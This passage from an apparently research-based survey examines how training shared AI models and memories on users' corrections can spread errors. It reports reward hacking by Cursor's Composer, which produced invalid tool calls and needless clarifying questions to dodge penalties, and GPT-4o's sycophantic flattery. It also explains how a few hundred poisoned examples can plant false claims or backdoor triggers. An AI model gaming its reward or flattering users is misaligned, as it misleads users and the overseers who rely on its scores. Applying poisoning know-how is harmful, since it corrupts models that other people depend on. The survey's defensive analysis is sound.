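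Sharing was easy here because each user asked for a different kind of work, so the model could tell from the request whether to write homework, grades or comments. Two students with opposite tastes in homework would have been a harder test. The student's preference shows why a company should not train shared weights on everything that pleases a user, since the teacher would presumably not want every student's assistant to get better at hiding its involvement.

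The general version's gains are easier to describe as improvements in competence. The agent solved 25% of the test problems that required tools when training combined scores for individual steps with the final result, compared with 19% when training used only the final result. On desktop tasks, it solved 33% and 31%, respectively.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor, whose code editor has its own AI model called Composer, already trains shared weights on what its users do. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described the process in March 2026:

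1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens from people's use of it.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version through its tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for serious losses in performance.
4. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Nearly all the feedback therefore concerns the version being trained. Training on older feedback would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. The feedback is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress.

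Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. With the improved version, agents' edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post does not give the original rates or the number of users. Still, the test measured real people doing their own work, which the other experiments on personal taste did not.

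Training also twice taught Composer to avoid bad scores without doing better work, which is called *reward hacking*. Composer uses *tool calls* to read files and run commands. In one case, Cursor was discarding examples with invalid calls, so Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

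In the second case, Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of editing, because part of the reward depended on its edits. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1 and a question scores 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, so asking a question scores better even if the request is clear. Nothing in Cursor's reward counteracted this shift as questions became more frequent, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

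Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people complain when a model doesn't do its job. That holds for failures users can see, but Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, so code that looks right but fails a month later could still earn a good score.

In *What I learned this week*, Patel describes how a coding company could also save the code that a user finally accepts after ten or more attempts, reward its model for producing similar code, and penalise the versions the user rejected. The outcome of a long exchange is better evidence than one complaint, though users can accept faulty code.

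Cursor added hints like those in OpenClaw-RL to its training for Composer 2.5. It inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, then trains the model to behave as though the hint were there. For example, if the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor also trained this version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, and that Cursor warned this had led to more reward hacking. Using synthetic tasks therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking.

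### General competence and average taste

After shared training, the model acts on a user's correction even when the correction is not in the conversation, including when it responds to other people. The effect on them depends on whether the original request already contained the reason for the correction. "I said YES or NO only" repeats an instruction that was in the prompt, so a model that learns from it becomes better at following instructions. A request for a more formal email may add a preference that the prompt did not mention. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, that reply led to strong penalties on words such as "Hey" and "Just". Training the shared weights on it would make other people's work emails more formal too.

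If users disagree, the weights learn a compromise. Suppose 100 people ask for the same email and then correct the draft. Seventy ask for a more formal version, and each of their corrections gives the word "Hey" a training signal of −2. The other 30 ask for a friendlier version, and each of theirs gives "Hey" a signal of +1. The average is −1.1, so "Hey" becomes less likely for all 100. The model can serve both groups only if its input distinguishes them, for example through a note in personal memory.

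The average may not represent most users, because hindsight self-distillation learns only from people who reply. About 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback ended after the first answer, so Kleine Buening and colleagues could not use them. If most people liked the casual email and left, the model would train only on replies from those who wanted the email changed. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the code avoids some of this bias, since it counts people who keep an edit without saying anything.

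Cursor's results probably mix the two kinds of gain. Almost everyone wants shorter delays and code that works. But people also delete working code because they dislike its style, and they differ in how many questions they want an agent to ask before starting. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would let people who share coding conventions pool their corrections without imposing those conventions on everyone else.

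## How wrong corrections spread through shared weights

Training shared weights on users' corrections can spread false corrections as well as true ones. A small group of users can make the same false correction often enough for the model to learn it. Training can also strengthen a mild bias that most users share, such as a preference for answers that agree with them. And an update about one narrow subject can change how the model behaves on others.

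### A small group making the same false correction

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested how far an ordinary user could change a shared model through ratings alone. The simulated attacker could ask questions and rate answers up or down, but could not write the answers or edit the training data. The attacker asked questions that led the model to produce a false statement some of the time, then rewarded the false version. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback and used the mixture to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model.

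The experiments tested three kinds of falsehood: facts about an invented animal, false financial news (such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index), and code that doesn't check whether a website is genuine. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were bad. Before training, the model chose a false statement about the animal over a true one 5% of the time. After training, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the attacker had phrased the questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the problem.

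Open-ended questions gave a different result. When the researchers asked what the animal was, the model mostly went back to its original answer, and the same was true of the financial news. The false content appeared only when they used 5,000 bad examples out of 10,000, and then in 16% of answers. A model can therefore lean towards a claim that someone presents to it, yet rarely produce that claim unprompted. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap. Its models learned to prefer the attacker's response in nearly all of the bad training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers on new prompts.

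Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write such code, so training only had to make it do so more often. If they are right, the false corrections most likely to spread are those that reinforce a mistake the model already makes occasionally.

The main experiments used KTO, which learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The attack was much weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The reported effect with DPO was 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. These figures suggest that the choice of method matters a good deal, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable.

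Direct access to the training data made the attack far stronger. When the researchers inserted the false statements as approved answers to ordinary questions, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Some methods in the previous section train on text from users, such as the code a programmer finally accepts. A mistaken user of such a system may have more influence than one who can only click thumbs up.

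Earlier work found the same weakness in coding assistants. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, built a code-completion system that kept training on its users' edits. A few bad edits, which fake accounts could submit, led it to suggest insecure code, advertisements and malicious software libraries. The existing defences they examined did not work. The researchers tested their own reconstructions of such systems, so a commercial product might have protections that theirs lacked.

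These experiments involved attackers, but the motive behind a correction doesn't change its effect on training. If members of an online forum mistakenly believe that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and they all correct the assistant to say so, their feedback could have the same effect as an attack.

### Why the number of bad examples can matter more than their share

A few bad corrections can change a model's answers even when mixed with thousands of good ones. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 bad examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the bad examples.

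A simplified calculation shows why. Training processes examples in batches of size B and makes one small change to the weights, or step, per batch. Suppose that it goes once through N examples, that n of them each push the model towards the same false claim by an amount g, and that the rest have no effect on that claim. The average push per step is then gn/N, and there are N/B steps, so the total push is

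(gn/N) × (N/B) = gn/B.

The total number of examples cancels out. More ordinary feedback makes each step's push weaker but adds steps in the same proportion.

This depends on the other examples being about something else. Ten thousand ratings of recipes and emails contain no information about whether the S&P 500 fell. If m users push equally hard in the opposite direction, the total push becomes g(n − m)/B. A hundred false corrections about a medicine therefore have little effect if 300 other people make the opposite correction, but they may succeed if nobody else mentions the medicine, so the model is easiest to corrupt on obscure subjects. The cancellation also fails if the company always trains for the same number of steps, because extra feedback then replaces some of the bad examples instead of adding steps.

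The best evidence that the number of bad examples matters comes from *backdoors*, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred bad documents were not enough, but about 250 worked for every model from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the bad documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. When the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples, whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

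A trigger favours an attacker because almost nothing else in the training data contains it, so nothing contradicts what the model learns about it. More of the training data would contradict a false claim about a common medicine. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors.

Adding clean data can make a bad lesson stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a type of bird and received a name that went out of use after the 19th century. When Michael later asked about other subjects, the model answered as though it were living in the 19th century 8.1% of the time. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received current bird names, that rate rose to 71.9% for Michael, and the model rarely answered anyone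 else this way.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between bad and clean examples. The bad examples alone don't show whether the old-fashioned names go with Michael or with questions about birds, and the clean examples rule out the second possibility. The effect still required a minimum number of bad examples, about 500 in a related experiment with 100,000 clean ones. A company that tests a suspicious batch of corrections by training a model on that batch alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the batch is harmless.

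Other studies found that the share of bad data matters. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an attack on reinforcement learning from human feedback needed at least 5% of the data to be bad. The attack tried to create a trigger that worked on any request, which is harder than changing one claim. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that a model's general quality also declines as the share of corrupted text grows.

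False opinions without a trigger are closer to ordinary wrong corrections, but the evidence doesn't settle whether their effect depends on the number of biased examples or on their share of the training text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) added text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Models of very different sizes shifted by similar amounts when the same fraction of their training text was biased. But the larger models were trained on more text, and so on more biased examples, which meant number and share rose together. Later training as an assistant removed much of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

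### A bias that most users share

A company could remove every fake account and organised group and still train its model badly, because ordinary users reward some responses that are bad for them. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of this.

The update began reaching users on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

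An invented example shows how an extra reward can make training favour flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have 30% of the weight, the honest answer scores 0.88 overall and the flattering one 0.83. At 50%, the scores are 0.80 and 0.85, so training favours the flattering answer. The two answers tie at 40%. Such a threshold would also explain why each of OpenAI's changes looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

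Collecting more ratings would not help, because we would only learn more precisely how much people like flattery. The mistaken recipe caused the same problem for cooking times.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem for different reasons:

- The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The test relied partly on thumbs ratings and on which answers people preferred, so it shared the bias of the reward that it should have checked.
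- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because the numbers were favourable. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the company had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

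The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also says no single default could suit 500 million weekly users, and promises more ways for people to adjust ChatGPT's personality for themselves. Some matters of taste would then be set for each user instead of in the shared weights, but a user who likes flattery could ask for more of it.

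OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much each change had contributed, so it is uncertain how much of the damage came from the ratings. OpenAI also found that the model's stored memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

### Side effects of a narrow update

A wrong correction may also do damage beyond its subject. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. After training on bad advice about cars, it suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

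The researchers traced the effect to patterns inside the model that resemble characters, including a "toxic persona". Such a character would give bad advice, so training on bad advice makes it more active and also brings out its other habits.

In these experiments, misalignment appeared only when a large share of the data was bad. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the 6,000 examples were subtly wrong, and with code it took 75%. Because the dataset size was fixed, we can't tell from these results whether the effect depended on the share of bad examples or on their number (1,500 for health). The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before the model's answers changed, so monitoring the model's internal activity could give an earlier warning.

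The advice in that study was harmful as well as wrong. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found the same effect with harmless errors. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports. When the training errors were in maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the most absurd ones. Few users would submit anything so absurd, so the higher figure is a poor guide to the risk from real corrections.

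A second experiment is more relevant because it changed one fact at a time, as a company might after accepting a correction. The researchers trained the model on false versions of 12 recent news facts. They used a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to estimate whether the model still represented the true version as true. The more strongly the model still represented the true version as true, the more misaligned it became (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another). Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the harm comes from training the model to make statements that contradict what it represents as true.

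For 11 of the 12 facts, training data that simply asserted the false version caused more misalignment than data that described a world in which it was true and had consequences. An automatic safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false datasets, so filtering for harmful content would not have prevented the problem.

This may affect true corrections too. If a function was renamed after the model's main training, the new name contradicts what the model learned, just as a false claim would. The researchers did not test events after a model's training data ended, so nobody knows whether such updates cause misalignment. If they do, training on release notes that explain the change might be safer than training on the new name alone. The experiments were also limited to LoRA training on Qwen and Gemma models.

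Training on false statements can also affect decisions in less dramatic ways. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false capitals, with 1,000 statements for each, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The researchers then had each model answer yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight capitals. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after training on true statements. But overall accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, because mixtures of true and false answers often led to a third city. Counting only the times the false capital was picked would miss these extra errors.

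They also studied a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, 183 people in New South Wales faced legal action of some kind, and police charged 24 over fires they suspected were deliberate. Facebook posts falsely said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires generated by models trained on these posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Some answers left out the false number but still described the arrests.

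Correcting the error afterwards may repair only part of the damage. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capitals, training on the correct answer restored the fact but not the decisions that depended on it. Wang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. After training on insecure code had made GPT-4o misaligned, training on about 120 good examples almost eliminated the misalignment, even when the examples were health advice rather than code. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than one trained on good code. A company that withdraws a correction would therefore need to retest both the claim and any behaviour that might have changed with it.

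### Limits on each account's influence

The simplest defence against a small group is a cap on how many corrections each account can add to a training run. If 100 bad examples are enough to spread a claim, a cap of two per account means an attacker needs 50 accounts instead of one. This protection depends on how hard it is to open accounts, which is why the fake accounts in Sun and colleagues' scenario are a problem.

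A cap also discards good data. If the maintainer of a software library submitted 40 accurate corrections after a new release, a cap of two would discard 38 of them. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) studies this trade-off for simple counts, where a cap distorts the totals by cutting the most active users' contributions.

*Differential privacy* is a more formal limit. Its purpose is to stop anyone from learning much about one person from a trained model, and it does this by limiting how much that person's data can change the result. Suppose that two datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one includes a certain user's data. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) gives the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any set S of possible results,

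Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the user makes little difference, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Training achieves this by limiting the size of each contribution to a weight update and adding random noise.

If the method limits each correction separately, someone who submits 100 of them can still have a large effect. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) studies the stronger version, which gives each user the same protection however many records they supply. That version is the relevant one here because it limits the combined effect of everything an account contributes.

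The guarantee weakens quickly as a group grows. For k users, e^ε becomes e^(kε). Suppose that without the group, training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that repeats the medicine claim. Ignoring δ, the table shows the highest chance the guarantee allows.

| Accounts in the group | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.27% | No limit |
| 50 | 15% | No limit |
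| 100 | No limit | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real group might achieve much less. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns the same bound into a theorem that a model's prediction stays the same as long as fewer than K users are malicious, where K can be calculated for each prediction.

Stronger differential privacy requires more noise, and the noise also grows with the number of weights being trained. Differential privacy limits the influence of true corrections as well as false ones. If only five programmers have reported the renamed function, a method that prevents five accounts from spreading a false claim will also prevent these five from teaching the model the new name.

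Neither defence would have prevented the GPT-4o failure. Suppose a million people each rate one answer, half of them rating flattering answers and half honest ones. Flattering answers get a thumbs up 75% of the time and honest ones 70%. Nobody exceeds a cap of one rating, and removing any one person changes either percentage by less than 0.001 points, so the five-point gap remains. Differential privacy would also preserve the gap, because it hides what is particular to one user but keeps what a large population has in common, which here is the preference for flattery that causes the problem.

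Per-account limits only partly protect against the side effects of narrow updates. They can stop one user from filling the training data with a false claim. But if a company accepts a single correction and has a model write hundreds of training examples about it, the account has still submitted only one. The company would have to count the generated examples against the limit too. These limits also can't help if the company's own staff choose the wrong fact to teach.

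## Sharing lessons between users without changing the weights

A company can also pass corrections on through a shared memory, where adding or deleting a lesson requires no training. But one message often contains both a lesson that would help everyone and a habit of the person who wrote it.

According to GitHub, its coding assistant, Copilot, saves facts about a repository (a project's collection of code), such as its build commands, for everyone who uses Copilot's memory there, but saves personal preferences for one user only. Copilot stored only repository facts until May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users* (2026). A naming convention could be a repository fact or a personal preference, depending on whether the whole project follows it or one developer likes it.

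### How ShareMem splits a correction

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system that gives each user's agent two private stores. One contains preferences, such as a naming rule. The other contains *experiences*, which are short procedures for particular kinds of task. A separate store contains experiences from all users, but no preferences.

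Suppose that Priya's agent writes a function to average a list of numbers, and the program crashes when the list is empty. She replies, "Check for an empty list before you divide, and end function names in _y." ShareMem would process her message as follows:

1. *Save the preference.* A model writes "End function names in _y" to Priya's preference store.
2. *Update her experiences.* A model reads the session alongside up to five related experiences from her own store. It can add, replace or remove an experience, or do nothing. Its instructions tell it to replace personal details with a reminder to look them up. It might write, "To average a list, handle the empty case first. Look up the user's naming rule before naming the function."
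3. *Update the shared experiences.* If her own store changed, a model compares the change with related shared experiences and makes a separate decision. If another user has already taught the same lesson, it can merge the two or leave the shared store alone.
4. *Find experiences for another user.* Tom asks for a function that averages exam marks. The system ranks his own experiences and the shared ones together, and gives his agent up to five.
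5. *Apply his preferences.* The system searches only Tom's preference store, and his agent can search it again during the task. It finds "Start function names with calc" and writes calc_average, with a check for an empty list.

In step 4, the system gives priority to experiences with a matching scope, such as the same website. But in the coding tests, all coding counted as one scope, so a lesson about the renamed function would have to mention version 3 in its text.

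Updating the private store first improved the results. When Hu and colleagues sent every session straight to the shared store, the average score on coding tasks fell from 69.3 to 65.6, and building the memory took about twice as many tokens. Another version, which added experiences but never revised them, scored 65.7. It kept more than 460 entries in the shared store for each of three groups of users, while the full system kept between 1 and 40.

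The group with a single shared entry had the highest score of the three. This suggests that experiences may help more by reminding an agent to look up the user's rules than by teaching it to code. Consistent with this, experiences in another test raised the coding score by 9.5 points when the agent could search the user's preferences during the task, but by only 1.4 points when it had to rely on the preferences retrieved at the start.

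### What strictly local storage loses

Hu and colleagues compared ShareMem with private memory on three benchmarks. Mind2Web tests whether an agent chooses the right steps on recorded web pages, and it involves no personal preferences. VitaBench 2.0 simulates services such as food delivery and travel booking for users whose preferences change. MemoryCode tests whether an agent follows coding rules from earlier sessions. The table shows averages over four models, as percentages for the first two benchmarks and as scores out of 100 for MemoryCode.

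| What the agent could use | Mind2Web | VitaBench 2.0 | MemoryCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No long-term memory | 36.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| The user's preferences | – | 22.0 | 64.6 |
| The user's preferences and experiences | 43.3 | 22.4 | 67.3 |
| The same, plus shared experiences (ShareMem) | 46.5 | 24.2 | 68.6 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences | – | 22.8 | 64.4 |

The difference between the third and fourth rows estimates how much performance is lost to missed promotion. Sharing lessons between users raised step success on Mind2Web by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model, and average success on VitaBench by about 1.8 points. On MemoryCode, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points. On both benchmarks that included user preferences, knowing the user's own preferences helped far more than sharing did.

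The design of the Mind2Web test favoured sharing, because Hu and colleagues divided the tasks among 20 simulated users so that nobody had any experience of the websites in their own test. They then redistributed the same tasks and repeated the test with one of the models. When users had experience of the relevant website for about half of their test tasks, the gain from sharing fell from 4.10 points to 1.30. When they had it for nearly all of them, sharing made the result 0.13 points worse. In the calculation for summary lengths, pooled data also mattered less as a user's own data accumulated.

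The gains also depended on good examples. The Mind2Web experiences were correct human demonstrations of each task. When Hu and colleagues replaced them with agents' own attempts, including failed ones, ShareMem's advantage over private memory fell from 4.7 points to 0.3. Users' corrections are neither perfect demonstrations nor unfiltered attempts, so the benefit of sharing them could fall anywhere in that range.

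In *FederatedSkill*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a larger disadvantage to isolation. They tested three agents on 20 kinds of office task, such as production planning. Each agent kept *skills*, which are written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that it loads for a particular kind of work. Most methods for improving skills rely on one party being able to read all the experience, as *FedSkillGit* (2026) points out. In FederatedSkill, agents instead send a server their proposed edits, with a score and a short explanation, and keep the full record of their work private. The server then writes a new set of skills for each agent.

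Sharing lessons among three identical agents raised the success rate from 37.4% to 45.8%. With three different models, the average gain was 5.8 points, but some results got worse. One model's success at auditing distribution centres fell from 75% to 50%. On five kinds of task, giving every agent the same skill produced success rates 10 to 12 points lower than writing a version for each agent. These agents differed in their models, not in their users' tastes, so even a technical lesson may need rewriting for the agent that receives it.

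### Using other people's preferences as hints

The last row of the ShareMem table is for a version that also retrieved other users' preferences. With all four models, this version had lower average success on VitaBench and a lower score on MemoryCode than ShareMem. It did slightly better on some measures of reliability. For example, two of the models succeeded slightly more often in all three attempts at a VitaBench task.

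As safeguards, this version reserved seven of the ten places in each preference search for the current user, labelled everyone else's preferences as weak hints, and told the agent that the current user's preferences took priority. Without the reserved places, fewer than two of the ten results belonged to the current user, and performance fell further.

Agents still copied other users' choices. One user's function names had to end in _y, but the agent wrote fn_gcd_chx because another user put "chx" in every name. Another agent ordered a hot milk tea for a user whose memory listed extra ice. A third task required an economy flight to Seoul, but the agent booked business class because a different user preferred it.

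Hu and colleagues had a model examine failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences. The model confirmed that the agent had copied those preferences in 235 of 6,809 failures on VitaBench and 166 of 4,904 on MemoryCode, or about 3.4% of each. The rate varied widely between models and reached 10.7% for Gemma on MemoryCode. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers checked only failures flagged by a first screening and did not measure how many cases the screening missed. Most of the failures probably had other causes, but ShareMem avoids copying by never showing an agent another user's preferences.

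### Blending personal and collective taste

Other people's preferences can still help predict someone's taste. *From Personal to Collective* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents LoGo, a system that combines a personal memory with a collective one built from everyone's histories. LoGo updates the collective memory period by period, so older habits gradually lose influence.

When the two memories disagree, a *mediator* balances them. For open models, the collective memory is an adapter trained on many users' data, and the mediator is a small personal adapter trained on one user's history. For closed models such as Claude 3.7, both memories are text, and the mediator is an instruction in the prompt to balance them. Neither version changes the main model's weights.

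LoGo's collective memory helped both users with little history and users with a lot. It raised accuracy at categorising news from 62.0% to 66.7% among the least active quarter of users. Among the most active quarter, it raised the score for tagging films from 0.51 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, and made the predicted tags more varied.

Two differences between the studies may explain why this seems to conflict with ShareMem's result that gains shrink with experience. First, Wang and colleagues tested the 100 users with the longest histories, so even the least active quarter were probably not new users. Second, the studies measured experience differently. ShareMem counted experience with the same website used in the task, whereas in Wang and colleagues' study, someone who had tagged hundreds of horror films may have given little evidence about how they would tag a comedy.

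The version with text memories had mixed results. When Claude had a profile of the user and one relevant past example, adding the collective memory raised film-tagging accuracy from 58.1% to 60.1%. When Claude had only the profile, adding the collective memory increased the average error in predicting product ratings from 0.24 to 0.29. An instruction to balance two memories doesn't specify which one the model should rely on.

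Wang and colleagues also divided users into groups with similar histories and gave each group its own collective memory. Accuracy on film tagging and news was higher with five, ten or 20 groups than with one. With 20, however, rating predictions became noticeably worse, perhaps because each group had too little data.

LoGo's approach makes sense for film tags, because people with similar tastes often choose similar tags, but it works poorly for explicit rules. If Tom wants function names to start with "calc", the agent should consult only his preferences, whatever convention is most popular among other programmers.

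### Pooling sessions to improve a skill

ShareMem learns from one user's session at a time. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from many users and groups them by the skill the agent used. A model compares the successes with the failures, then refines the skill, creates a new one or leaves it unchanged. The system tests each change overnight and distributes it only if it does better than the current version.

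Comparing users can help separate a general fault from one person's problem. If a skill fails for one user but works for seven others, the problem may be that user's setup. In one of the paper's examples, an agent trying to read messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, had the wrong port number (part of the address for a network connection). The improved skill included the right number, so later agents could connect immediately. This correction helps everyone with the same setup, but it would mislead an agent whose software used a different port.

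Ma and colleagues simulated eight users over six days. Scores rose from 54.0% to 60.3% on social tasks, 22.7% to 34.6% on search, 11.6% to 21.8% on creative work and 24.0% to 32.0% on safety tasks. Some of these gains may be due to chance. The entire rise in the safety score and the second of two rises in the search score, from 30.0% to 34.6%, each followed a night when the system had retested its existing skills without changing them. Each daily figure is the best result so far, so a lucky test can raise the score and later, worse results won't lower it. The experiment also didn't compare these agents with ones that learned only from their own users, so the gains don't measure how much is lost when a lesson that should be shared stays with one user.

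A smaller test gives a better idea of which lessons are worth sharing. After one round of improvement, the agent's success rate at saving a report rose from 28.3% to 100%, because it had lacked details such as where to save the file and in what format. Its success rate at working out deadlines rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%. Ma and colleagues think written procedures help less when a task depends on interpretation.

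### Harmless habits that cause errors for others

A shared memory can also give one user's conventions to people who never asked for them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this *unintentional cross-user contamination*. The first user is not mistaken and means no harm, but the system reuses their instruction where it doesn't apply. The researchers tested GPT-4o agents that answered questions from two hospital databases or helped people in a simulated Slack workspace. They describe three types of contamination:

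- *A changed meaning.* One user asks how many patients the hospital admitted "last year", meaning the past 12 months. A later user means the calendar year, but the agent counts the past 12 months.
- *A changed format or calculation.* One user wants a dashboard to show only "zero" or "nonzero". A later user asks how many times a patient visited the hospital and gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
- *A changed procedure.* One user wants each medical procedure counted once per patient. A later user wants the most frequent procedures overall and gets a ranking based on the first user's method.

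Depending on the setting, contamination affected 57% to 71% of later runs on tasks that the agents had otherwise completed correctly. These rates mainly measure how often an agent misapplies a convention once it has retrieved it, not how often contamination happens in practice. The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand and paired them with similar questions from later users. The hospital agents also retrieved four of the only five entries in their memory, so they were very likely to see the convention.

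Yang, Li and colleagues then had a model remove personal conventions from each session before storing it. In Slack, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. In the hospital databases, it fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%, because the memory also stored the code used to answer each question. For example, one user asked for the size of a change in a patient's breathing rate, ignoring its direction, and the agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. The cleaning step deleted the request but kept the code. A later user who wanted the change between the first and last readings got 26 instead of −1.

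Users may not notice such errors. In one of the hospital databases, before any cleaning, 98% of the contaminated runs that failed gave a wrong answer and 2% gave no answer. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest storing a cleaned description of the task and having the agent write new code each time. ShareMem's experiences are closer to such descriptions because they describe a procedure in words. But ShareMem also relies on a model to remove personal details, and how often that step fails was not measured in its tests.

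A procedure that contains no personal preferences can still suit one profession better than another. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents*, refined a skill for handling PDF files using work from one profession at a time. The version for project managers improved their results by 11.7 points, and the version for data scientists improved theirs by 6.2. Using either version for the other profession reduced performance by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers might need a summary for executives, while data scientists need to extract data for analysis. A shared experience therefore needs a label for the kind of work it came from.

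Sometimes the wording of a correction doesn't reveal its scope. In one of the Slack tests, a user and the agent agree that #general is only for official announcements. Another user later asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general, and the agent posts it in #random, halving its audience. Yang, Li and colleagues count this as contamination. But if the rule applies to the whole workspace, the agent was right to avoid #general, although it should have told the user. The stored text would be the same either way, so the system needs to find out who the rule applies to. According to GitHub (2026), when Copilot asks permission to save a memory, it now shows users whether only they or everyone contributing to the repository will see it, which gives them a chance to catch this kind of mistake.

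## Judging whether repeated corrections are independent evidence

It may be clear which users a correction would apply to but not whether the correction is true. One test is to wait until several users have made the same correction. Their agreement is good evidence only if each of them is usually right and they didn't all get the claim from the same source.

### When a majority of users is right

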